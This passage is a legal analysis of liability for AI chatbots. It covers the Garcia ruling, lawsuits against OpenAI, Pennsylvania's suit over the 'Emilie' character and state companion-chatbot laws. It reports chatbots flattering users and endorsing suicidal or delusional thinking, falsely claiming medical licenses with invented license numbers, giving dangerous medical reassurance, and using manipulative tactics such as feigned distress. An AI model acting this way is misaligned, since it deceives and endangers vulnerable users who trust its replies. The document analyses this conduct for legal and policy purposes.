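| Unjust enrichment | Survived | Access to the app might not be a fair return for Sewell's fees and data |
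| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Failed | The conduct was not outrageous enough and was not directed at Garcia |

Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The dismissal of Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress suggests that people who have suffered only distress may struggle to recover damages. In Florida, the claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and Sewell interacted with the app only through a screen.

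### Design and content

American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products in product liability cases. Plaintiffs have lost such suits over video games and films that had allegedly inspired killings. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Judge Conway instead distinguished between the app's design and the ideas expressed in it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver. The app was a product in that case because the plaintiff objected to how it worked, not to any idea it conveyed.

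Garcia complained that Character.AI did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters to use human mannerisms such as stuttering. Those complaints could support a product liability claim, but a complaint about the ideas a character expressed could not.

It is hard to classify sycophancy as either design or content. The woman in the medication example would argue that the operator made a design choice when it trained its model to agree with emotional users, and that tests can detect this choice without anyone judging a particular reply. The operator would answer that the content of one reply harmed her. Conway's ruling helps the woman somewhat, because Conway treated the stuttering as design even though it also reached Sewell as words on a screen.

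The more her claim depended on what the reply said about medication, the more it would resemble a lawsuit over a book's contents. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable and had no duty to check the book's facts. But that publisher had not written the book, whereas a chatbot's operator controls the model that writes the replies.

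### A duty based on foreseeable risk

Character Technologies also argued that it owed Sewell no duty of care because it had no special relationship with him. In Florida, a duty to prevent someone's suicide ordinarily requires custody or control over that person, as when a hospital admits a patient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. Conway still found a duty, because releasing Character.AI to the public had created a general and foreseeable risk of harm. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates such a risk, and who can control it, must reduce it or take sufficient precautions.

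This duty helps users because it does not depend on trust, so they don't have to prove that the company was a fiduciary. But it is a duty to take precautions rather than to tell the truth, so a company might satisfy it with age checks and crisis alerts while its chatbot kept flattering people.

Garcia's evidence that the risk was foreseeable included Google employees' concerns that users of an earlier chatbot model might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Conway thought Google's internal research could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done to correct the problem. Even so, her reasoning suggests that an operator's own sycophancy tests could be strong evidence against it.

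Of the surviving claims, failure to warn is the closest to a duty of candor, because it makes a company liable for staying silent about a danger. But the silence must have caused the injury, and the claim fails if the user already knew of the danger or didn't read the warnings the company gave. Garcia could say that she would have acted on a warning to parents, while an adult user would have to show that she would have acted on a warning about her own use. In the medication example, she might have to prove that she would have called her prescriber if the app had told her how readily its model agreed with emotional users.

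The deceptive practices claim would probably help the woman less, because she knows that she is talking to software. Garcia's claim survived because Sewell allegedly believed the characters were real. Garcia did not allege that he believed the therapist characters were licensed.

Garcia settled with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, before any trial, so no jury decided whether the app's design was defective or caused Sewell's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between design and content, either. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

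### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Many of the suits against OpenAI use similar theories. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco's Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination puts cases with common questions before one judge. The suits concern GPT-4o and came from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

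The plaintiffs in the California suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). MLex describes all 12 suits as wrongful death suits, but the list in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes one by Allan Brooks, who spent weeks believing in imaginary discoveries but survived. The parents of a young man named Shamblin, who died by suicide in 2025, filed another. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed confidant or therapist and to keep talking to suicidal users instead of disengaging, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

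A federal suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself is going ahead separately from the state cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause it. His ruling concerned the suit's overlap with the state cases, not OpenAI's legal duties. As of early December 2026, no judge in the suits against OpenAI appears to have decided whether the company owes its users a duty of care.

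### A pastor's blood clots

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, brought the suit that most resembles the medication example. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), says he turned to ChatGPT after doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting his test results and offering to plan his treatment, and it allegedly suggested seeing a doctor less often as their conversations grew longer.

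ChatGPT later told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. When he reported dizzy spells, it allegedly advised him to rest in a recliner and said his condition would not be serious until he had at least eight more episodes. In July 2025 he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT called "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. His doctors said his immobility had probably caused the clots.

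If this is true, ChatGPT left out the fact he most needed, much as the companion app did with the woman. The October 2024 reply also helps him because it shows that the model could tell a user to see a doctor. OpenAI can hardly call that precaution impractical. But the complaint alleges only that ChatGPT failed to direct him to urgent care "in many instances", which implies that it sometimes did, and a jury would need to see those replies too.

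The pastor's eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorized practice of medicine, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. He also alleges that, before he was injured, OpenAI had acknowledged the risk of "emotional overreliance" in its safety report on the model. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care (MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, 2026). In a similar suit over a fatal overdose, a family alleges that ChatGPT recommended drug doses, contrary to the safety measures OpenAI uses to assess its models (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). A company's own standards are useful evidence of what it thought was reasonable, though they do not settle what the law requires.

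None of the claims reported from these suits is for breach of fiduciary duty, so Marks's argument that courts can recognize AI fiduciaries without new legislation remains untested. The pastor's allegations would fit such a claim fairly well. He confided in ChatGPT for months, uploaded his medical records and, he says, lost the ability to make sound decisions without it, which resembles the "domination and influence" that North Carolina's courts look for. His lawyers may have seen little reason to bring a fiduciary claim because they would first have to prove a relationship of trust, which claims for defective design do not require.

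### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

A claim for negligent misrepresentation concerns a particular statement, so it avoids some of the difficulty over products and ideas. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal took five elements from a decision of Canada's Supreme Court and found that Moffatt had proved them all. The woman in the medication example would have more trouble:

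| Element | Moffatt | Medication example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The airline was providing a service to a customer | Arguable, because she pays for companionship, not medical information |
| Untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement | The chatbot misdescribed the refund rule, and an employee admitted that its words were "misleading" | The reply sounds like an opinion but implies that stopping was medically safe |
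| Carelessness | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Fairly strong, because the operator's tests had revealed the problem |
| Reasonable reliance | Customers need not check one part of a website against another | Disputed, because the app is not a medical service |
| Resulting loss | Moffatt paid $650.88 more than the bereavement fares would have cost | She must prove that a better answer would have prevented her relapse |

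Air Canada's defense in *Moffatt* was weak. An employee represented the airline, which did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. It also relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. A company with experienced lawyers would contest every element of the claim. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analyzed the problem rather superficially.

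### Free advice and harm that is not financial

American law treats careless statements differently depending on the harm they cause. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers financial loss from information that a business supplies to guide other people's business transactions, so, like section 551, it is a poor fit for a decision about medication. Section 311 covers physical harm to someone who reasonably relies on false information given carelessly. It can apply even if the speaker is not a professional and does not charge for the information, as long as the speaker gives it while pursuing its own interests and should realize that someone's safety may depend on it. A free app that earns money from advertising could meet that description.

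California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). Several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, and he then allegedly molested a student at his next school. The court held that the references could be misleading half-truths, and that their writers owed the student a duty because the risk of physical injury was foreseeable. This precedent could matter in the California cases against OpenAI, because a chatbot reply that praises someone for stopping her medication but omits the risk of relapse is also a half-truth.

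The court limited that duty to cases involving physical injury or a special relationship. If the woman became manic and crashed her car, she would have a physical injury. If she instead lost her job and her marriage, her claim would be much harder to win, since courts have long been wary of awarding damages for psychological harm alone. It is uncertain whether they would treat the relapse itself as a physical injury.

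Some emotional advice also makes no factual claim. If a chatbot told a user that her sister did not deserve her, the user could hardly prove the statement false, even if she regretted acting on it.

Operators can also argue that nobody reasonably relies on a fictional character. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare talking to a chatbot with a game of make-believe, in which users pretend a companion is real without believing it. They quote a woman who said of her chatbot boyfriend, "I don't actually believe he's real". Character.AI has told users that everything its characters say is made up.

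But people take real information from fiction. Readers of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, one of the examples Voinea and colleagues use, know that Prince Myshkin never lived but can still learn from the novel how Russians of the time dressed. Similarly, a user may know that her companion's childhood is invented and still believe what the chatbot tells her about her medication. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for foreseeable harm, partly because they can monitor and change a chatbot after releasing it, which a novelist cannot do with a published book. Their argument is moral, but the same control would help to show that an operator had been careless.

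### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Websites have defeated many suits by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, for example, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but generally not Meta.

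Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. That wording is a serious problem for chatbot operators, because their own models generate the replies. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied a website immunity for discriminatory questions it had written and required users to answer, but protected it for what users wrote in an open comments box. A chatbot's reply is more like the questions. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect text generated by AI, and the law's two original sponsors have also said it does not. These statements are not rulings, and no appeals court appears to have decided the question.

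The order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida does not mention Section 230, so *Garcia* does not settle whether that law's immunity covers a chatbot's replies. An operator could still argue that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote. That argument would be most convincing if the chatbot had quoted a web page accurately, and least convincing if it had invented a claim or tailored its answer to a user's mistake. Character.AI could also point out that users create many of its characters by writing a name and description. But Garcia alleged that those characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and a company loses the immunity if it is responsible for a reply even "in part".

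Section 230 would therefore probably not protect the operator in the medication example, since nobody else wrote the reply. The plaintiff would still have to prove one of the claims described above to hold the operator liable.

### A wider duty to tell the truth

All these claims depend on an identifiable injury. In their 2024 article, Wachter and colleagues describe a less visible harm. Language models confidently state small errors and oversimplifications, which people repeat and later models may learn from. Each may do little damage, but together they could degrade what a society knows.

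European law offers few remedies for this. Wachter and colleagues found that its duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular sectors, professions and public bodies. Advertisers must describe products accurately and scientists must report honestly, but a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot belongs to neither group. The company would probably not count as a host under the EU's Digital Services Act, so it could not claim a host's immunity, but it would also escape the duties that large platforms have to limit misinformation.

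One promising precedent is a 2013 German case about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be responsible because its own program had produced the suggestions, and users expected them to have some real connection to the name. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but once someone told it about a violation, it had to act and prevent similar ones. The ruling protected the man's reputation, so it might not apply to errors that defame nobody.

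Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to minimize careless speech. It would apply to companies that provide language models and to those that build commercial products on them, so it could cover the maker of a companion app. These companies would have to make their models more accurate, draw on diverse sources, and report publicly on how they do so.

This duty might do little for individual users. Wachter and colleagues set aside losses such as financial harm because existing law already deals with them, but in the American cases it seems to do so unevenly. Better sources would not prevent sycophancy either. Wachter and colleagues also blame companies' incentives, which is more relevant to sycophancy because accuracy is secondary in a model built to maximize engagement.

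The duty is also vague. A company could measure sycophancy, but it could not easily tell when it had reduced careless speech enough. Requiring diverse sources might also conflict with requiring accuracy. Some websites urge people to stop taking psychiatric medication, and the woman needs sound clinical guidance more than a representative range of opinion.

A broader objection is that a government with the power to make chatbots truthful might start deciding what is true. Wachter and colleagues anticipate this and say that no single public or private body should decide what is true. They would regulate how companies investigate and justify claims, with the public taking part. That is a reasonable way to handle disputed history, but it seems slow and indirect for questions clinicians already agree on, such as whether stopping bipolar medication can cause a relapse.

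## Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies and false claims to be a licensed professional

A state can enforce its licensing laws without an injured user, so it does not have to prove that a better answer would have prevented the harm, which is the hardest part of many private suits. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under its medical licensing law because a chatbot had claimed to be a psychiatrist. The Shapiro Administration called this the first such enforcement action announced by an American governor. California and seven other states have passed laws aimed at chatbots that pose as clinicians or offer therapy.

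### The investigator's conversation with "Emilie"

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a department investigator tested Character.AI. Working in Harrisburg, he opened a free account with his government email address and made a character to use when talking to others. He searched for "psychiatry", found many characters, and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, the platform had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with "Emilie".

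The investigator told the chatbot that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed medical training at Imperial College London, seven years in practice and full registration as a psychiatrist with the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it answered, "I actually am licensed in PA", and mentioned a period of work in Philadelphia. It then gave a license number, PS306189, that is not valid for practicing medicine in the state.

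The conversation in the complaint does not support Governor Josh Shapiro's claim, in remarks his administration published soon after the suit, that the chatbot's information was "really dangerous". A real psychiatrist might also have mentioned depression and offered an assessment to someone with those symptoms. On the state's theory, the replies were unlawful because they did not come from anyone with a license.

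### Why the state does not need an injured patient

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful to practice medicine, or to "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a license. It also forbids anyone but a medical doctor to claim to practice medicine or to be authorized to practice it, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in some other way. The state can therefore win without proving that "Emilie" treated anyone. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the state relies on both Emilie's claim to be a licensed doctor and its use of the title of psychiatrist.

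The medical board can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice, and under the Act "it shall not be necessary to show that any person is individually injured". Patients usually can't judge a doctor's competence before treatment, so the state checks it in advance, and waiting for an injury would defeat the purpose of that check. In *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission v. Israel* (1947), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to unlawful conduct in general, treating the violation of a statute as enough harm to justify an injunction.

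The state also does not have to show that the chatbot fooled anybody. An ordinary fraud claim would fail because the investigator knew he was talking to software and did not rely on what it told him.

The state seeks a correspondingly narrow remedy. It wants the court to stop the company's chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", as quoted in WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. It has asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, but not for damages, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). The suit would therefore not compensate a user who had followed bad advice from "Emilie".

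The state may have more trouble showing that the company itself did what the Act forbids. The complaint alleges that Character Technologies practices medicine "by allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the platform, and the complaint does not identify who created this one. If a user wrote the description, the company could argue that the user chose the title and claim immunity for it under Section 230. The company would find it harder to deny responsibility for the license number, which its own model generated unless the character's creator supplied it.

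Pennsylvania sued without having a statute on AI in health care, so other states with broadly worded medical licensing laws could bring the same kind of case, as Troutman Pepper Locke points out. They have had the opportunity since at least June 2025, when the Consumer Federation of America sent its complaint about therapist chatbots to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states.

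### The role-play defense

Character Technologies responded that its characters "are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. This is a serious defense, since an actor who plays a surgeon on television is not practicing medicine. The description of "Emilie" cast the user as a patient, and the investigator took part through a character he had made, so a court might see the conversation as a scene between two fictional characters. A ban on all fictional doctors would also prevent harmless uses, such as a nurse rehearsing how to challenge a senior colleague.

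But an actor on television doesn't respond to viewers' own symptoms. The comparison is much weaker when a user describes a real illness and asks whether the doctor character is licensed where he lives. He is trying to find out whether he can trust the advice. He may have seen a general notice that everything the character says is made up, but the reply to his specific question contradicts it.

A court could allow medical characters but require them to drop the role when a user describes their own illness. That rule would be difficult to apply because a model often cannot tell real symptoms from invented ones. The investigator's messages, for example, looked like those of someone who was depressed. A rule about license numbers would be much easier to follow. The company could stop its model from claiming a current license or giving a license number, and this would harm few stories.

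Character Technologies' own rules may also weaken its defense. The Consumer Federation of America alleged in 2025 that therapist chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms broke those platforms' terms of use. If so, Character Technologies had already prohibited some professional role-play but had not prevented it.

The company might also raise a free-speech defense. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, has upheld New Jersey's license requirement for out-of-state telehealth doctors without applying strict First Amendment scrutiny, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*.

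### The company's bankruptcy

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's request for an injunction. Character Technologies, the defendant, may soon no longer own the platform. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12 and is seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2, it reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform, including its AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. The buyer plans to keep the platform running. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

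Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania's case fits that exception well because the state wants an order rather than money. The sale complicates the case more because an injunction against Character Technologies might not bind the new owner. Even if the new owner bought the assets free of old claims, it would still have to follow the Medical Practice Act, and the state could sue again if "Emilie" went on claiming to be licensed.

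### False license numbers on five other sites

Other companies' chatbots have also posed as licensed doctors. In June 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) described a test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots by the news organization Spotlight PA. A reporter chose an existing doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when prompted.

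When the reporter asked Replika's chatbot if it was a doctor, it replied that it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. This is weak evidence that Replika deceives people about credentials, because a user who does that knows they invented the doctor. "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie is more troubling because the character already existed and had more than 1,300 followers. It suggested that the reporter's symptoms might come from depression.

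ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances, which is useful evidence for a regulator that a company can prevent the false claim. The test did not measure how often ordinary users encounter such claims, and it was not designed to measure the quality of the medical advice. A chatbot could pass by refusing to invent a license number and still agree with all of its user's mistakes.

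### State laws on titles, claims and services

California's Assembly Bill 489 took effect in January 2026. The state already restricted terms that imply a health care license, such as "Dr." and "M.D.", and the new law lets licensing boards enforce those restrictions against companies that develop or deploy AI systems. The law covers a system's advertising and its "functionality", so a company can violate it through a chatbot's replies even if its marketing is accurate. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

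California's statute applies directly to whoever develops or deploys the system, so a California board would not have to argue that the company was practicing medicine, which is a difficulty in Pennsylvania's case. A company could still dispute whether a title in an obvious fiction implies a license, but the statement "I actually am licensed" explicitly claims one.

Other states go further and restrict the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Nevada and Illinois both passed their laws in 2025, but what counts as a "ban" differs between them.

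Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 prohibits AI companies from doing two main things. A company may not represent that its system can provide professional mental health care, or knowingly program the system to make that claim. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $15,000. The knowledge requirement could help a platform whose users write the characters, at least until a regulator or journalist shows the platform what those characters are claiming.

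Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act focuses on the service being provided. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

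These laws would treat "Emilie" and the reply in the medication example differently:

| Law | Main target | "Emilie" | Reply approving the decision to stop medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Unlicensed practice and false claims to be authorized | Probably a violation, unless the role-play defense succeeds | A violation only if the reply counts as practicing medicine |
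| California's AB 489 | Titles and wording that imply a license | Probably a violation | No violation, because the chatbot claimed no license |
| Nevada's AB 406 | Claims to provide mental health care, and systems programmed to provide it | A violation if the company knowingly programmed the claim | Probably no violation if the app is programmed for companionship |
| Illinois's Act | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Probably a violation if the chatbot is offering therapy | Uncertain; the operator would say it offers company |

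The medication reply is the more dangerous of the two, but none of the four laws clearly forbids it. California's AB 489 is the easiest to apply because an examiner can search conversations for particular words, but this focus on wording also means it has the least effect on advice. Illinois's definition of therapy might cover an app sold for emotional support, since emotional support is meant to improve how people feel. But if a court read the definition that broadly, the Act might ban much of the companion chatbot business, which the legislature probably did not intend.

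### Whether professional standards imply professional status

Licensing law seems to leave no room for a duty of candor. If a chatbot practices medicine, its operator is breaking the law and has to stop, however honest the advice. If it does not, the operator can argue that a doctor's duty to warn patients does not apply. A state that required chatbots to meet clinical standards might therefore appear to concede that they practice medicine.

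Courts faced much the same problem with unlicensed people. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor with no medical license treated a woman who then became paralyzed. New York's highest court held that the missing license did not in itself prove that he had been careless. But by offering treatment he had held himself out as qualified, so he had to show the same skill and care as a licensed practitioner, even though he was not one. New York's legislature later helped injured patients by making unlicensed practice evidence of negligence.

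By that reasoning, a company could be liable for poor advice from a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist, even if no one accepts that the chatbot was one. The standard could include a psychiatrist's duty to warn about the risks of stopping a drug. A false claim to a license would then help establish how accurate the advice had to be, in addition to breaking a licensing rule. The company would answer that the chiropractor actually treated his patient, whereas its characters only pretend to treat users. That answer is less convincing if the user described a real illness and the chatbot told her what to do about it.

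Legislatures can also set standards for a product without deciding which profession it resembles. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews heart monitors for accuracy without treating them as cardiologists. North Carolina's SB 624 similarly proposes a separate license for chatbots that deal with health information. The dilemma therefore arises mainly under the older licensing laws, where the usual response to unlicensed practice is to forbid it.

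To defend a character as fiction, a company has to argue that sensible users do not take the character's advice seriously. That argument suits a platform that sells entertainment, but it is awkward for a company that advertises emotional support and wants users to take its chatbot seriously.

### Accurate advice from chatbots that claim no license

The woman in the medication example never asked whether her companion was a doctor, and it never claimed to be one. Pennsylvania could argue that the companion practiced medicine by approving her decision, since the Medical Practice Act defines medicine broadly enough to include preserving people's health. But the same argument would apply to ChatGPT whenever it answered a medical question, and perhaps to a friend who told her the same thing. A court would probably require more, such as a claim of expertise or an offer of treatment.

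An operator worried about that argument could program its chatbot to decline medical questions and refer users to their doctors, as Replika's did at first in the Spotlight PA test. This would be better for the woman because the chatbot would no longer encourage her, but it still would not tell her why she should call her prescriber today instead of waiting for her next appointment. As operators grow more afraid that giving useful medical information will count as practicing medicine, their chatbots are likely to give less of it.

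Bans on AI therapy can also remove the wrong products. Illinois bars licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, so a clinic there could not offer Therabot as therapy, even with clinicians supervising it. An untested companion app that promises to be "always on your side" has a better chance of staying on the market if it avoids the word "therapy". Supporters of the ban can reply that very few therapy chatbots have had a trial like Therabot's, and that the commercial ones Moore and colleagues tested performed poorly. This reasonably supports a temporary ban with an exception for products that perform well in trials. To write that exception, a legislature would have to decide how accurate a chatbot's advice must be, which it does not have to do for a rule about titles.

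## State companion chatbot laws and what they require operators to disclose

California, New York, Utah, Washington and Oregon have passed laws on companion or mental health chatbots, but none of these laws sets a general standard of accuracy. They mostly enforce the most modest part of candor, which is that a chatbot should not mislead people about what it is. Some also forbid chatbots from manipulating children's emotions, and from January 2027 New York will forbid many chatbots from flattering children. JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws in July 2026. More may follow, since JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026.

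### What California's SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says most of it took effect in January 2026. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company markets it, so a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users could be covered. The law exempts bots "used only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but ChatGPT may not be exempt because many people also use it for comfort.

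SB 243 requires an operator to tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. A company that advertises an "AI companion" could argue that no reasonable person would be misled, and omit the notice. This test suits most users but not Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef with cognitive deficits who set out to meet a Meta chatbot. The law does not specify whether courts should adjust the test for vulnerable users, as the FTC does when a company aims its ads at them.

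SB 243 also does not expressly prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be human. If a chatbot insisted that it was a real woman, the claim might mislead a reasonable person, and the operator would then have to post a notice that it is AI. But the chatbot could keep making the claim, and the user would have to decide whether to believe it or the notice.

Operators have additional duties to users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to AI and, at least every three hours, remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An operator that never asks about age may not know which of its users are minors. Operators must also show all users a statement that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

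SB 243 also requires some candor toward the public. An operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data. A high number could mean that the app has many distressed users or that it detects them well. Neither the protocol nor the number shows how often the chatbot endorses users' mistakes, so an operator could meet the law's disclosure requirements without publishing its sycophancy tests.

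Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a 15-year-old spends six hours a day on an app for ten days, and the operator knows his age but never sends the reminders, he misses two a day. He could claim $20,000 if each missed reminder is a separate violation, but he would still have to show that the lack of reminders caused him a real injury. The law defines a violation no more precisely than North Carolina's loyalty bill does.

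The woman in the medication example would have no claim under SB 243, because she knew her companion was software and the law does not regulate what the companion told her about her medication.

California added to these rules on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. An auditor judging whether a chatbot is safe for children might well test it for sycophancy, but the law's reported aim is to protect children, not to make answers accurate for everyone.

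### When other states require a notice

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, requires disclosure whether or not anyone would be misled. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), operators must tell every user at the start of a conversation that they are "not communicating with a human", though they need to give this opening notice only once a day. They must repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

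New York's article covers fewer products than California's SB 243 does. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a chatbot is an AI companion only if it remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition also excludes chatbots "primarily designed and marketed" for research or efficiency, which gives the maker of a general-purpose chatbot a better argument that it is exempt than it has in California.

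Washington's notice rule is similar to New York's, but its definition of a companion chatbot is closer to California's. The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), or HB 2225, requires operators to give notice that the chatbot is not human. Adults must receive it at the start and every three hours, and minors every hour. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice. This second requirement protects adults as well as children and closes the gap that SB 243 leaves. It would have applied to the messages that told Wongbandue "Big sis Billie" was real.

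The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, applies only to mental health chatbots. It defines these as chatbots whose conversations resemble confidential talks with a therapist, and which the company says, or a reasonable person would believe, can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user first uses it, when the user returns after more than a week, and whenever the user asks. A chatbot that denied being software when asked would therefore violate the law. A companion app sold for emotional support might fall within the definition, but its operator would argue that no reasonable person would expect it to help manage a mental health condition.

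### Washington's eight manipulative techniques

Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a child into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or prolong one. The law lists eight examples, only some of which involve saying anything false:

- **Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship.** The message could be entirely true. The objection is that the chatbot is trying to bring a child back.
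- **Excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use.** This covers some flattery. It would not clearly cover a chatbot that calmly agrees with a mistake, because agreement isn't always praise.
- **Imitating a romantic partner.** A chatbot that declares its love claims a feeling that most people think software does not have. But the ban also covers romance that both sides treat as a story.
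- **Feigned distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account.** This is the clearest ban on an emotional falsehood. It matches the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.
- **Encouraging isolation from family and friends, or complete reliance on the chatbot.** "They don't understand you as I do" may be false, but advice to skip a family dinner is harmful even though it states no fact.
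- **Encouraging children to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults.** Here the chatbot need not deceive the child at all. It asks the child to be less candid with someone else.
- **Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often.** A claim that a child needs the app would usually be false, while "stay a bit longer" is only a request.
- **Asking for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship.** An operator can make this true by locking a character behind a payment, but it remains a way of using a child's attachment to make a sale.

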